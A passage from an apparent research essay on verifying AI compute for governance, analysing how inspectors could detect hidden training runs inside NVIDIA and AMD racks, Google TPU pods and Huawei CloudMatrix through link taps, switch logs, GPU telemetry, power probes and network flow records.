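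Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds each, and nacicankaya expects more at 224 gigabits per second. This delay is large for NVLink but should matter little in training. A message between two GPUs would pass through two retimers, one on each side of the switch. A ring all-reduce among eight GPUs takes 14 such transfers in a row, so the retimers would add about 1.7 microseconds. With the Llama 3 settings, each GPU takes part in roughly 500 tensor all-reduces per step if each copy of the model processes its 16 texts one at a time. The retimers would therefore add less than a millisecond to a step of about six seconds.

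Users might notice the delay more. Generating one token with the same model takes 252 all-reduces, so the delay would add about 0.4 milliseconds per token. nacicankaya puts typical response times at 10 to 100 milliseconds per token, so answers would arrive 0.4 to 4% more slowly. These estimates leave out any bandwidth loss the delay might cause.

nacicankaya gives no price for either device, but expects both to be costly and complex and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could start. A verifier would also need some way to check that the vendor's monitoring output is complete. This may be difficult if the vendor is based in the country under inspection.

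AMD's competing rack, Helios, may be easier to monitor. Its 72 GPUs are joined by an Ethernet-based interconnect (AMD, *AI Networking Built for Scale*, 2026), and many Ethernet switches can already copy traffic from one port to another. If the switches in Helios can do this at full speed, a verifier might not need new chips. AMD also advertises live monitoring of the switches, but this is a tool for the operator, who could alter its reports during an inspection. Helios can also run several separate jobs at once, so traffic that leaves the rack may belong to only one of them.

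### The largest model that fits

How much an inspector misses by not seeing inside a rack depends partly on how large a model can train there. A common training recipe uses 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter itself, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the parameter and eight for two running averages that guide the updates. Storing some of these numbers less precisely could cut the total to about eight bytes. A GB200 rack holds the training state of a model with 0.8 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each, or 1.7 trillion at eight.

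Newer racks hold more memory. The GB300 NVL72 has 20 TB of GPU memory and the Vera Rubin NVL72 has 20.7 TB, according to NVIDIA. Helios has 31 TB. Rubin Ultra, NVIDIA's next GPU, will have 1 TB in each package, according to Shilov's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*. A new rack called Kyber will hold 144 of these packages.

The table below also shows how long each rack would take to carry out 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The times are based on an assumed speed of 40% of each GPU's peak for four-bit numbers, the fastest format it supports.

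| Rack | GPU memory | Parameters that fit | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.4 TB | 0.8–1.7 trillion | 1.1 years | 110 years |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20 TB | 1.3–2.5 trillion | 9 months | 73 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 20.7 TB | 1.3–2.6 trillion | 4 months | 31 years |
| AMD Helios | 31 TB | 1.9–3.9 trillion | – | – |
| Rubin Ultra, 72 packages (announced) | 72 TB | 4.5–9 trillion | 2 months | 16 years |
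| Rubin Ultra, 144 packages in Kyber (announced) | 144 TB | 9–18 trillion | 1 month | 8 years |

AMD's post gives no training speed for a whole Helios rack. The Rubin Ultra times assume that each package trains twice as fast as a Rubin GPU, in line with its advertised speed. The parameter counts are upper limits on what fits in GPU memory, because training also has to store activations. An operator could fit a somewhat larger model by moving part of the training state to the CPUs' memory, but this would slow training.

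The Rubin rack is the newest that NVIDIA sells. NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that the rack had shipped, and Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that it is already running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud. Kyber, the rack planned for Rubin Ultra, has reportedly been delayed to 2028. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, cites the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which blames the delay on the large circuit board that connects the rack's components. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, points out that NVIDIA responded that its roadmap was intact but did not address the reported delay. Rubin Ultra may therefore spend its first year in racks of 72 GPUs.

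Kyber would also be harder to tap with retimers, because its NVLink traffic runs through circuit boards and there are no cables to open.

### Could one rack train a frontier model unseen?

nacicankaya writes that an "NVL576" could pretrain what now counts as a frontier model in a single rack. The name needs some care. It originally meant a Kyber rack, with NVIDIA counting the four chips in each of the 144 packages separately. NVIDIA now uses it for eight racks of 72 packages each, joined into one NVLink domain by copper and optical links. The claim is about the single rack.

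The limit is time rather than memory, since a Kyber rack could hold the training state of a model with at least 9 trillion parameters. Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which a Kyber rack could do in under four months. Leading developers rarely publish totals for their newest models, but the largest runs probably take well over 10²⁶ operations. The rack would need more than nine months for 10²⁶ operations and about eight years for 10²⁷. So the claim holds for a model at the level of 2024, but probably not for the largest models of late 2026.

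Even these times are optimistic. Training mostly with eight-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did for V3, would roughly triple the GB300's times in the table and double the others. Meta got about 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers, but training at lower precision usually achieves a smaller share of a chip's peak, though that peak is higher.

The limits are tighter on racks that customers can already buy. NVIDIA's example of a training job for Rubin is a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, whose training state would fill the GPU memory of four to eight Rubin racks. A developer would need about 63 Rubin racks to complete 10²⁷ operations in six months using four-bit numbers, or twice as many using eight-bit numbers. Those racks would have to exchange gradients over the scale-out network, where optical taps can sample that traffic.

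A single Rubin rack could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about two and a half months using eight-bit numbers, and the model's training state would fit in the rack's memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations at six per parameter per token. The original run sent expert and pipeline traffic between 256 servers, but a repeat in one rack would send none of it over the scale-out network. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less computation, so a rack could also do that without exposing this traffic to monitoring on that network.

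nacicankaya considers a secret job inside one copper rack arguably the worst case for a verifier. However, the operator would still have to send instructions in and get results out. A repeat of DeepSeek-V3 would also need tens of terabytes of training text, and a fine-tuning job would need the original model's weights. Storage taps should catch both if they cover every route into the rack.

### Encrypted NVLink

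A copper tap might also record encrypted data that the verifier can't read. Chips with confidential computing features process data inside a sealed part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt whatever leaves it. This is meant to protect a customer's data even from the company that runs the data centre. NVIDIA describes Rubin as its first platform to extend such an environment to a whole rack, including NVLink.

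If the GPUs encrypt their messages before sending them, a retimer or a switch that forwards messages without decrypting them will copy only encrypted data. The verifier could still count bytes and record when they moved, but could not compare the contents with a replay. If the hardware also deletes its keys after each session, nobody can decrypt the recording later.

So far this is mostly a problem for future racks. On Hopper GPUs such as the H100, data passes through encrypted buffers between the CPU and GPU, which slows transfers. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt this traffic directly, but only if the CPU supports it too. NVIDIA's comparison of its two CPUs lists confidential computing as supported on Vera but unavailable on Grace, which the GB200 and GB300 racks use. In April 2026 nacicankaya judged NVIDIA's system not yet mature enough for production training and did not expect efficient encryption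 across the network before Rubin. Production shipments of Rubin began that autumn, so any large training run inside a sealed rack would be very recent.

A verifier could ask operators to leave the feature off. nacicankaya argues that customers would lose little privacy, because most AI companies that promise privacy rely on measures such as deleting logs, and taps at the data centre's boundary would catch an operator sending customer data out. But the taps would not stop the operator from reading the data inside the building. This matters to developers who rent racks from a cloud company, because an encrypted rack also protects their model's weights from that company.

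## Google's TPU pods: thousands of chips inside one boundary

A training run can stay inside a rack of 72 GPUs, where outside taps can't capture its traffic, but a large run would take years. A Google pod could finish one much sooner because it connects thousands of TPUs in a single scale-up domain. A pod of Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, has 9,216 chips (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025, *From silicon to softmax*). The TPU 8t, a training chip that Google announced in April 2026, comes in pods of 9,600 (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

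### Cubes, fibres and mirrors

A pod is made up of 64-chip cubes, with four chips along each edge. Copper cables connect neighbouring chips inside a cube, and optical fibres leave from its six faces. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) describes the same 64-chip cubes in every generation from TPU v4 to 8t. An Ironwood cube fills one rack, but an 8t cube probably fills two, since ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports 300 racks per 8t pod, or 32 chips per rack.

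The design goes back to TPU v4, which Google has used since 2020. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, explain that optical links cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones, so Google used copper for every link that fits within a rack. A v4 cube has 16 optical links on each of its six faces, or 96 in total. Each optical link joins two faces, so a cube accounts for 48 optical links and 144 internal copper ones, which makes about a quarter of the pod's links optical.

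The fibres run to optical circuit switches, which contain tiny mirrors that tilt to reflect light from one fibre into another. The two fibres then act as a single cable until the mirrors move again. Unlike an ordinary network switch, which reads the address on each packet of data and forwards it, an optical circuit switch doesn't read any of the data passing through it. A v4 pod has 64 cubes and 48 of these switches.

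Google's software can move the mirrors to join any free cubes in the pod into a "slice" for one job, even if their racks are far apart. If a cube fails, the switches can connect a spare in its place. The chips in most slices form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which the last chip in each row connects back to the first to form a ring. This suits an all-reduce because each chip can pass its partial sums to the next one around the ring. Engineers often use one dimension of the grid for data parallelism and the other two for model parallelism.

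The grid also rules out the modified switch trays that could copy traffic in NVIDIA's rack, because a TPU cube has no switch trays. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) describes a small switch inside every v4 chip that forwards messages for neighbouring chips. Google would have to redesign the TPU to build a monitoring port into that switch.

### How large a run fits in one pod

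nacicankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside a TPU pod without crossing a tap between pods. Memory is no obstacle. An Ironwood pod has 1.77 million gigabytes, enough for the training state of a model with about 110 trillion parameters at 16 bytes each.

The table shows how long a run would take, again assuming 40% of peak speed. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists a peak of 4,614 trillion eight-bit operations per second for each Ironwood chip. For the 8t, Google gives a four-bit peak of 12,600 trillion operations per second. Gupta and Mugazambi write that four-bit numbers double the throughput, so the eight-bit figures below assume a peak of 6,300 trillion for the 8t.

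| System | Chips | 10²⁶ operations, 8-bit | 10²⁷ operations, 8-bit | 10²⁷ operations, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 6 years | 62 years | 31 years |
| TPU v5p pod | 8,960 | 1.9 years | 19 years | – |
| Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 68 days | 1.9 years | – |
| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 48 days | 16 months | 8 months |

The v5p pod had almost as many chips as an Ironwood pod, but each chip was ten times slower at eight-bit work. A frontier run now fits inside one pod because chips have become faster, since the number of chips per pod has hardly changed. The estimates could be too high or too low. Jouppi and colleagues report that a large language model trained at about 60% of peak speed on TPU v4, and at that rate an Ironwood pod would need 45 days for 10²⁶ operations. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak, it would need four and a half months.

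In six months of eight-bit training at 40% utilization, an Ironwood pod could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations and an 8t pod about 3.8 × 10²⁶. An Ironwood pod could perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used to train Llama 3 405B in under a month. nacicankaya's warning is therefore right for runs up to a few times 10²⁶. To finish 10²⁷ operations in six months, a developer would need four Ironwood pods or three 8t pods.

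Google is clearly planning for runs larger than one pod. Its new Virgo network can connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 pods, and Gupta and Mugazambi write that Google's software can train on more than a million chips. In a run that spans several pods, the pods have to combine their gradients over links that a verifier could tap. Virgo might make this traffic easier to monitor, because ServeTheHome reports that it is a dedicated network for TPUs, whereas earlier pods used Google's general data-centre network. The 8t racks reach storage and other services through a separate network called Jupiter, so a tap on Virgo would record mostly traffic between accelerators.

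Developers still have a strong reason to keep model-parallel traffic inside the pod. An Ironwood chip can exchange 1,200 GB/s with other chips in its pod, counting both directions, but Google Cloud lists only 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB/s, for its connection to the data-centre network. For the 8t, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives 19.2 terabits per second inside the pod and 400 gigabits outside, which is half Ironwood's ratio but still a large gap.

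Google also sells a version of the chip for serving models, the TPU 8i, in pods with up to 1,024 active chips. A verifier could not assume that these pods are used only for serving, because a pod running at 40% of its four-bit peak would finish 10²⁶ operations in about nine months.

### Why the fibres are hard to split

Any job that spans more than one cube has to use the optical links, so taps there would catch every large run. The number of links is not the main difficulty, since a v4 pod has 96 optical connections for every 64 chips, or 1.5 per chip, compared with one link per GPU out of the Supermicro pod. The v4 pod's optical connections all lead to the same 48 switches, which would give the verifier a convenient place to tap them.

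The difficulty is that Google sends light in both directions through the same fibre at the same wavelengths, whereas most optical links use one fibre for each direction. A device called a circulator at each end of the fibre separates outgoing from incoming light. It has three ports. Light that enters the first port leaves through the second, and light that enters the second leaves through the third. The transmitter is connected to the first port, the fibre to the second and the receiver to the third, so outgoing light goes into the fibre and incoming light goes to the receiver. This halves the number of fibres and switch ports. Without circulators, a v4 pod would need 96 switches, according to *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023).

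nacicankaya gives two reasons why such a link is hard to tap. The tap would need circulators of its own to separate the two directions, and these lose a lot of light. The optical switch also uses up much of the link's loss budget before anyone adds a tap. Urata, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mission Apollo*, put the loss in Google's switch at up to 2 dB. The ordinary 400-gigabit link in the Supermicro pod can lose only about 2.7 dB in total. Google designed its own transceivers to tolerate more, but the switch and the circulators take up much of the extra allowance.

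Connectors and splitters can also reflect a little of the outgoing light back to the receiver, where it interferes with the incoming signal, which has the same wavelength and has weakened along the way. Google therefore requires its switches to reflect less than one part in 6,300 of the light, and its transceivers use signal processing to remove some of the interference. Any component a verifier adds could cause more reflections.

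It might still be possible to fit a splitter. The first of nacicankaya's problems may be smaller than it sounds, because copies of light travelling in opposite directions leave a four-port splitter by different ports. The links may also have some light to spare. On a v4 pod, Liu and colleagues measured error rates about a hundred times lower than the links' error correction can handle. If noise in the receivers causes most of these errors, a rough calculation suggests that a 90/10 splitter would reduce this margin to about fourfold. The link would still work, but with much less protection against ageing lasers and dirty connectors. This would need testing on real hardware, and newer pods may have different margins.

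The alternative is to replace the transceivers with ordinary ones that use a separate fibre for each direction, which would double the number of switch ports the pod needs. Jouppi and colleagues say the whole optical system, including fibres, transceivers and switches, accounts for less than 5% of a v4 pod's cost, so doubling it would add less than 5%. That could still be well above the roughly 0.2% that nacicankaya estimates for taps between GPU pods. The operator would also have to rewire a working supercomputer. nacicankaya suggests that faster transceivers could carry the same traffic over fewer links, avoiding the extra switches.

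### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 is a scale-up domain of 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in 16 racks. It has more than five times as many chips as NVIDIA's NVL72 rack but may be easier to monitor, because thousands of optical links connect its eight-chip servers. Expert and pipeline traffic between servers therefore travels over fibre, while in an NVL72 it stays on copper. If each fibre carries light in only one direction, as is usual, a verifier could try simple splitters on the fibres, provided the transceivers have enough light to spare. The splitters would not capture tensor traffic within a server.

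CloudMatrix is also much slower than a TPU pod. Its peak is about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so at 40% of peak it would take around 26 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A frontier run would need many of these systems, and gradients would cross the links between them. So a verifier needs to know what kind of links a scale-up domain uses as well as how many chips it contains.

### What the switch settings could show

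The positions of the mirrors in a TPU pod's switches contain useful information, even if nobody can tap the fibres. When a v4 user asks for a slice of more than one cube, Google's scheduler picks the cubes and a program called Pod Manager tells the switches how to connect them. Zu and colleagues write that each such job gets its own set of connections. On TPU v4, these connections keep the same shape for the whole job, so a log of the switch settings would record how many chips worked together and for how long.

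nacicankaya does not propose using the settings as evidence, and neither do Google's papers, which discuss them in connection with performance and reliability. The idea here is an inference from how the switches work.

The simplest use would be to calculate an upper limit on the size of a run. A slice cannot perform more operations than its number of chips times their peak speed times the duration of the job. At Ironwood's eight-bit peak, 10²⁶ operations take at least 250,000 chip-days, which is 27 days on a full pod or about four months on a slice of 2,048 chips. The verifier could rule out a run of that size in any slice that used fewer chip-days than this, without seeing any of the operator's data. The log would also be far smaller than recorded traffic.

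This could narrow the search considerably, because only 8% of the v4 slices in Google's sample had 2,048 chips or more on one day in November 2022. Another 29% were smaller than a cube. Those slices would not appear in the log, since they need no optical connections, but they are far too small for a frontier run.

The shape of a slice gives a weaker clue. Jouppi and colleagues note that pipeline parallelism may suit a long, thin slice of 4 × 4 × 32 chips better than an 8 × 8 × 8 cube. Liu and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter model trained 3.3 times faster on 4 × 4 × 256 chips than on 16 × 16 × 16, while a 150-billion-parameter model did best on 16 × 16 × 16. The best shape depends on the batch size as well as the model, so a verifier could not identify the model from the shape alone, but could ask why a declared job used an unusual shape.

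The settings have serious gaps as evidence. They don't show whether connected chips are training a model, idle, or serving users, which Ironwood pods also do. Separate slices can work on the same model by exchanging gradients over the data-centre network, so the verifier would have to add up their computing or tap that network too. Google's own software would write the log, so the verifier would also need to confirm that it is genuine. Each switch has two cameras that help keep its mirrors aligned, and a verifier might be able to use them as an independent check. Someone would still have to inspect the fibres to confirm which cube is attached to each port and that no cables bypass the switches.

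## Reading the chips when the links cannot be read

A verifier who can't copy the traffic inside a copper rack can still measure the chips. Training includes a backward pass, followed by an update in which a program called the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters. Both steps affect a chip's power draw and memory use. In 2026 several research groups tested whether an outsider could recognise training from these effects.

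### Counters on the GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs constantly report measurements of their own operation. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these measurements once a second: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and how much data is sent and received over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server. None of them exposes the model or its data.

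The study comprises 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference workloads, and 19 non-AI workloads, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into short windows, calculated 166 statistics for each, and gave these statistics to a random forest, which takes a vote among several hundred decision trees.

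With 30-second windows, the classifier distinguished training from everything else 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows without training. Each GPU goes through 2,880 windows a day, so a rack of 72 GPUs doing only permitted work could set off over 6,000 false alarms daily. A verifier would have to wait for repeated flags before acting.

Disguised training was harder to catch. A classifier trained only on ordinary work never caught some disguises, while one trained on examples of every disguise caught them all. A real inspector would also meet new disguises, so the most useful test left one of the 20 families of disguise out of the classifier's training data at a time. Detection of the omitted family averaged about 92%, but it was below 90% for five families and only 43% for the worst, where the attacker had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

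Rahman and Tajdari did not test the classifier without its link counters, so it is unclear whether those counters helped. They write that the classifier learned to recognise the NVLink traffic of multi-GPU training, but the only link counters among its nine inputs measure PCIe. It can only have picked up NVLink traffic indirectly, perhaps through power or utilisation. NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring software reports NVLink throughput, so adding that counter would be an obvious experiment for copper racks.

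### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one H200 GPU and sampled it about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, and 680 of training disguised in four ways.

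Their classifier sorted ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser's update, when the current dips briefly because the chip spends most of its time moving data in and out of memory. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second, so much cheaper equipment would probably work.

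The next table shows how often the classifier recognised training, as 95% intervals across the 17 models. For the last column, the classifier's training data included the other three disguises but not the one being tested.

| Kind of training | Trained on ordinary work only | Trained on the other disguises too |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% |
| Three easier disguises | 74–100% | 99–100% |
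| Hardest disguise | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Hardest disguise, with an extra rule that looks for the optimiser's dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The disguises were also expensive. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report costs, they slowed training by 28 to 69%.

These results may not carry over to other workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the published classifiers on recordings from another H200 NVL setup with a much smaller model. The classifier trained on disguised workloads detected all three runs that combined training with inference, but it also labelled every recording of prompt processing as training. The one trained only on ordinary workloads rarely made that mistake, but it missed one of the three runs completely. The recording equipment and workloads differed between the studies, so this is not a clean comparison, but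 it suggests that a verifier can't simply download a classifier and trust its output.

Kimpson's alternative is to learn what the declared work looks like and flag everything else. This needs no examples of training or of disguises. It also fits an agreement under which operators declare all their work, because anything undeclared is then a violation whether or not it is training. In one day of recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time.

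The method depends on trustworthy reference recordings. If the inspectors forget to record a declared workload, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms, which makes the mistake obvious. If the operator manages to train while the inspectors are recording, the monitor may miss hidden training later. Inspectors therefore have to witness the recording and test the monitor afterwards with known examples of training. They also need recordings from several days, because in one check a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

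### Who controls the readings

The basic weakness of on-chip counters is that software under the operator's control reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could invent the values or replay old ones from permitted work, and that a better classifier would not help.

A cloud company can use the counters to check on its customers, because a customer doesn't normally control the software underneath the rented machine. An international inspector checking the cloud company lacks this advantage, because the company does control that software. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their results conditional on three protections: a tamper-proof way to read the counters, signatures on the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is the approved version. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant readings and verified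 monitoring firmware of this kind don't exist yet.

An external probe doesn't rely on the operator's software but requires access to the building. Someone also has to make sure nobody moves the probe or feeds the GPU through another cable. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this to require inspectors on site more or less continuously.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to monitor GPUs without trusting either the GPU or its host computer. A remote challenger sends the GPU a calculation with fresh random inputs, checks the answer and measures how long it took. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer arrives late. Three versions of the test use different parts of the chip: one searches for a rare hash value, one runs a long series of steps that can't be done in parallel, and one multiplies large matrices.

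The fourth version tests memory. The challenger fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that needs all of that data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. In the experiment, a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of the H100's memory, and this was detectable from the delay.

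These tests show that a chip is busy, but not what it is doing. All the competing jobs were language models running inference, and Monfared and colleagues give no rates of false alarms or missed cases. The first three tests also use a lot of power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test has little effect on power use or legitimate work, but it takes up 60 GB, three quarters of the memory on a standard H100. It seems best suited to chips that the operator claims are idle, since no legitimate work should need that memory.

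| Method | Cost to the operator or verifier | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | No measurable slowdown, but needs protective hardware that has yet to be built | The counters, the software that reads them and the channel that carries the readings |
| Current probe (Gargiulo and Kulp) | A probe and recorder for the GPU, plus access to the site | Its own probe and the physical security around it |
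| Timed challenges (Monfared and colleagues) | Extra power and slower service, or 60 GB of GPU memory | Assumptions about how fast the hardware can answer |

Combining methods should help, because a disguise that works against one measurement may show up in another. Rahman and Tajdari also ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer connected to a metered wall plug. Several disguises that altered the GPU's readings made the computer's main processor work much harder. This did not appear in the GPU counters, but the wall plug recorded more than 100 watts of extra power.

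### How much work a power reading allows

Many proposed rules apply only above a certain amount of computing, so an inspector may need to know how much work a chip did as well as what kind. Power looks promising for this because every operation uses energy. If a chip performs *F* operations per second at *r* joules each, and its memory, fans and other overheads draw *P*₀ watts, its total power is

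*P* = *rF* + *P*₀.

A meter measures only *P*. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that *r* varied by a factor of about 25, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers being multiplied. A chip can therefore do very different amounts of computing with the same energy.

They estimated how much undeclared work this uncertainty could hide, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in its declared number format. Even if the verifier knows that format, the worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16. They demonstrated the lower figure with pairs of runs that used the same total energy. The upper figure comes from pessimistic assumptions that may not all be possible at once. It can exceed one because the undeclared work could use a simpler number format, in which the chip does more operations per second.

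Replaying the declared work would show how much energy it should have used. This could cut the upper figure to 0.34, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and hence its energy use. Verifiers currently have no trustworthy way to measure clock speed from outside. Kimpson and colleagues get the figure down to about 0.06 by also assuming that the hidden work resembles a real language model and that the chip was never cold and idle. A power meter alone therefore isn't enough to enforce a limit on computing, although it could be a useful check on other evidence.

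### From one chip to a rack

Almost all of this evidence comes from single GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and so did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight GPUs in one server and detected at least 99.6% of disguised multi-GPU training on average, even when the classifier had no examples of the disguise. The multi-GPU training runs they list used data parallelism, including the fully sharded kind, but none used tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism, which a rack of 72 GPUs is built for.

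The optimiser's update, the best clue in the probe study, could be much harder to find in a large run. Every training recording in that study contained at least one complete update. DeepSeek-V3 took 19.9 seconds per step, so about three quarters of five-second recordings would contain no update. Each update would also be shorter, because each chip would update fewer parameters. In the study's full-training runs, a single H200 updated at least 4 billion parameters. In a run like Llama 3 405B, each of the 16,384 GPUs would update only about 25 million if the copies of the model divide the update among themselves.

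Chips that share a job have to wait for one another, which creates a signal that a single chip doesn't have. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, note that the training rhythm changed the power draw of a lone A100 by only about 0.4%. In their model of a large cluster, power draw drops by about 30% whenever the chips stop computing to combine gradients. A program that tracked this rhythm in simulated readings from a whole data centre caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, using only two readings a second. The most effective disguise escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs, but in small experiments it nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model.

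These results come from simulations. The program looks for a cycle that repeats every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but the training steps of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took longer than 3.3 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues say the search could extend to slower cycles with longer stretches of data, though they did not test steps this long.

A bigger problem is that operators already have good reasons to remove the signal, because sudden power swings strain the electrical grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives GPUs extra work during the pauses, which completely removed the power pulses on a large training cluster. Racks can also contain energy storage. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that a store holding *E* joules can absorb a swing of Δ*P* watts for about *E*/Δ*P* seconds, and slower swings pass through. Capacitors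 in a rack cover swings lasting milliseconds to seconds, so a meter outside the rack may not detect the rhythm of short training steps.

Moving the meter to the chip side of the storage solves that problem but not the first one, because the chips do draw steady power while the software is running. A fast probe might still be able to distinguish the extra work from training. Probes would also be harder to fit than in the experiments, where the H200 was a separate card with its own power cable. A GB200 board carries two GPUs and a CPU, so a probe on the board's supply would measure all three together. Kimpson's study did not test one probe on several GPUs.

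Even a perfect classifier for single chips would not show whether the chips are working together, as link traffic can. Seventy-two GPUs that are all training could be training one large model or 72 small ones, and the difference matters for a rule about large models. If their power draw dips at the same moments for days, they are probably sharing a job. Testing this would require synchronised recordings from a whole rack, with and without power smoothing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to measure multi-GPU training with an external meter but do not yet have the equipment.

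## Switch flow records that show how a model is split

Network traffic records, unlike readings from single chips, can show which chips are working together, and they don't expose any content. Cloud companies already use traffic measurements to work out how customers have split their models, because knowing which connections a job depends on makes faults easier to find.

A flow record lists the source, destination, size and timing of a stream of packets. Many AI clusters run on Ethernet and use RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets one server write directly to another's memory. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that standard tools can often capture this traffic because RDMA messages travel inside ordinary internet packets. Headers and other overhead often add only a few percent to the large messages used in training, so byte counts on the network are close to the amount of data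 the GPUs exchanged.

### Period, partners and volume

A training job runs the same program at every step, so each GPU exchanges data with the same few partners in the same order. The model's dimensions largely determine how much each GPU sends. *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026) reports that in a real training run of an 18-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs, flows competed for the same links on 65,870 occasions, but in only 1,488 different combinations. Each combination came up 44 times on average.

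Suppose a verifier has flow records from a cluster where a developer is training a dense model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. The training runs on 64 servers with eight H100s each. It uses 8-way tensor parallelism inside each server, eight pipeline stages and eight copies of the model. Each copy processes 131,072 tokens per step, in 32 batches of 4,096. The verifier knows the number and type of GPUs but nothing about the model.

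The verifier first has to separate this job from others on the network. It can do this by ignoring storage traffic and linking every pair of servers that regularly exchange data. Servers linked directly or through other servers probably belong to the same job.

Next, the verifier can tell pipeline traffic from gradient traffic by how often each occurs. Pipeline messages pass between the same two servers many times per step, in both directions. GPUs holding copies of the same part of the model exchange gradients mostly in one large burst towards the end of the step. The time between bursts is the length of a step, and the pipeline messages in between show when each stage was working.

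| In the flow records | Value in this example | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time between large bursts | About 2.2 seconds | Length of a training step |
| Servers linked by frequent messages | Chains of eight | Eight pipeline stages |
| GPUs linked by the large bursts | Groups of eight, all in different servers | Eight copies of the model |
| Data each GPU sends per burst | 3.8 GB | About 1.1 billion parameters per GPU |
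| Size of each frequent message | 67 MB | Tokens per message times width is about 34 million |

The parameter estimate comes from solving the all-reduce formula for gradient size. With eight copies, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of its gradients, so 3.8 GB corresponds to 2.2 GB of gradients, or 1.1 billion two-byte numbers. Each copy occupies 64 GPUs, which gives 70 billion parameters. This assumes two-byte numbers. If the developer summed gradients in 32-bit numbers, as Meta did for Llama 3, the same 3.8 GB would mean only 35 billion parameters.

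The verifier can then roughly estimate the batch size from the length of a step. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 512 H100s perform about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations in one step. At six operations per parameter per token, that is enough for about a million tokens, or 4,096 per pipeline message. Dividing 34 million by 4,096 gives a width of about 8,200, close to the true value. In practice the verifier would have to guess the 40% utilization, and the estimates of batch size and width would be off by as much as the guess.

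### How Alibaba Cloud infers a customer's layout

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does something similar with less information. Alibaba Cloud rents out more than 40,000 GPUs for training and looks for network faults by sending small test messages, or pings, between the servers' network cards. Pinging every pair in a job with 2,048 cards takes over half an hour, while a typical training step on the platform takes about 30 seconds. The company wants to ping only the pairs that the job uses, but for privacy reasons it can see little of how customers build their models, and it can't modify the software inside their containers (the isolated environments where their jobs run).

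SkeletonHunter therefore works out the layout in several steps:

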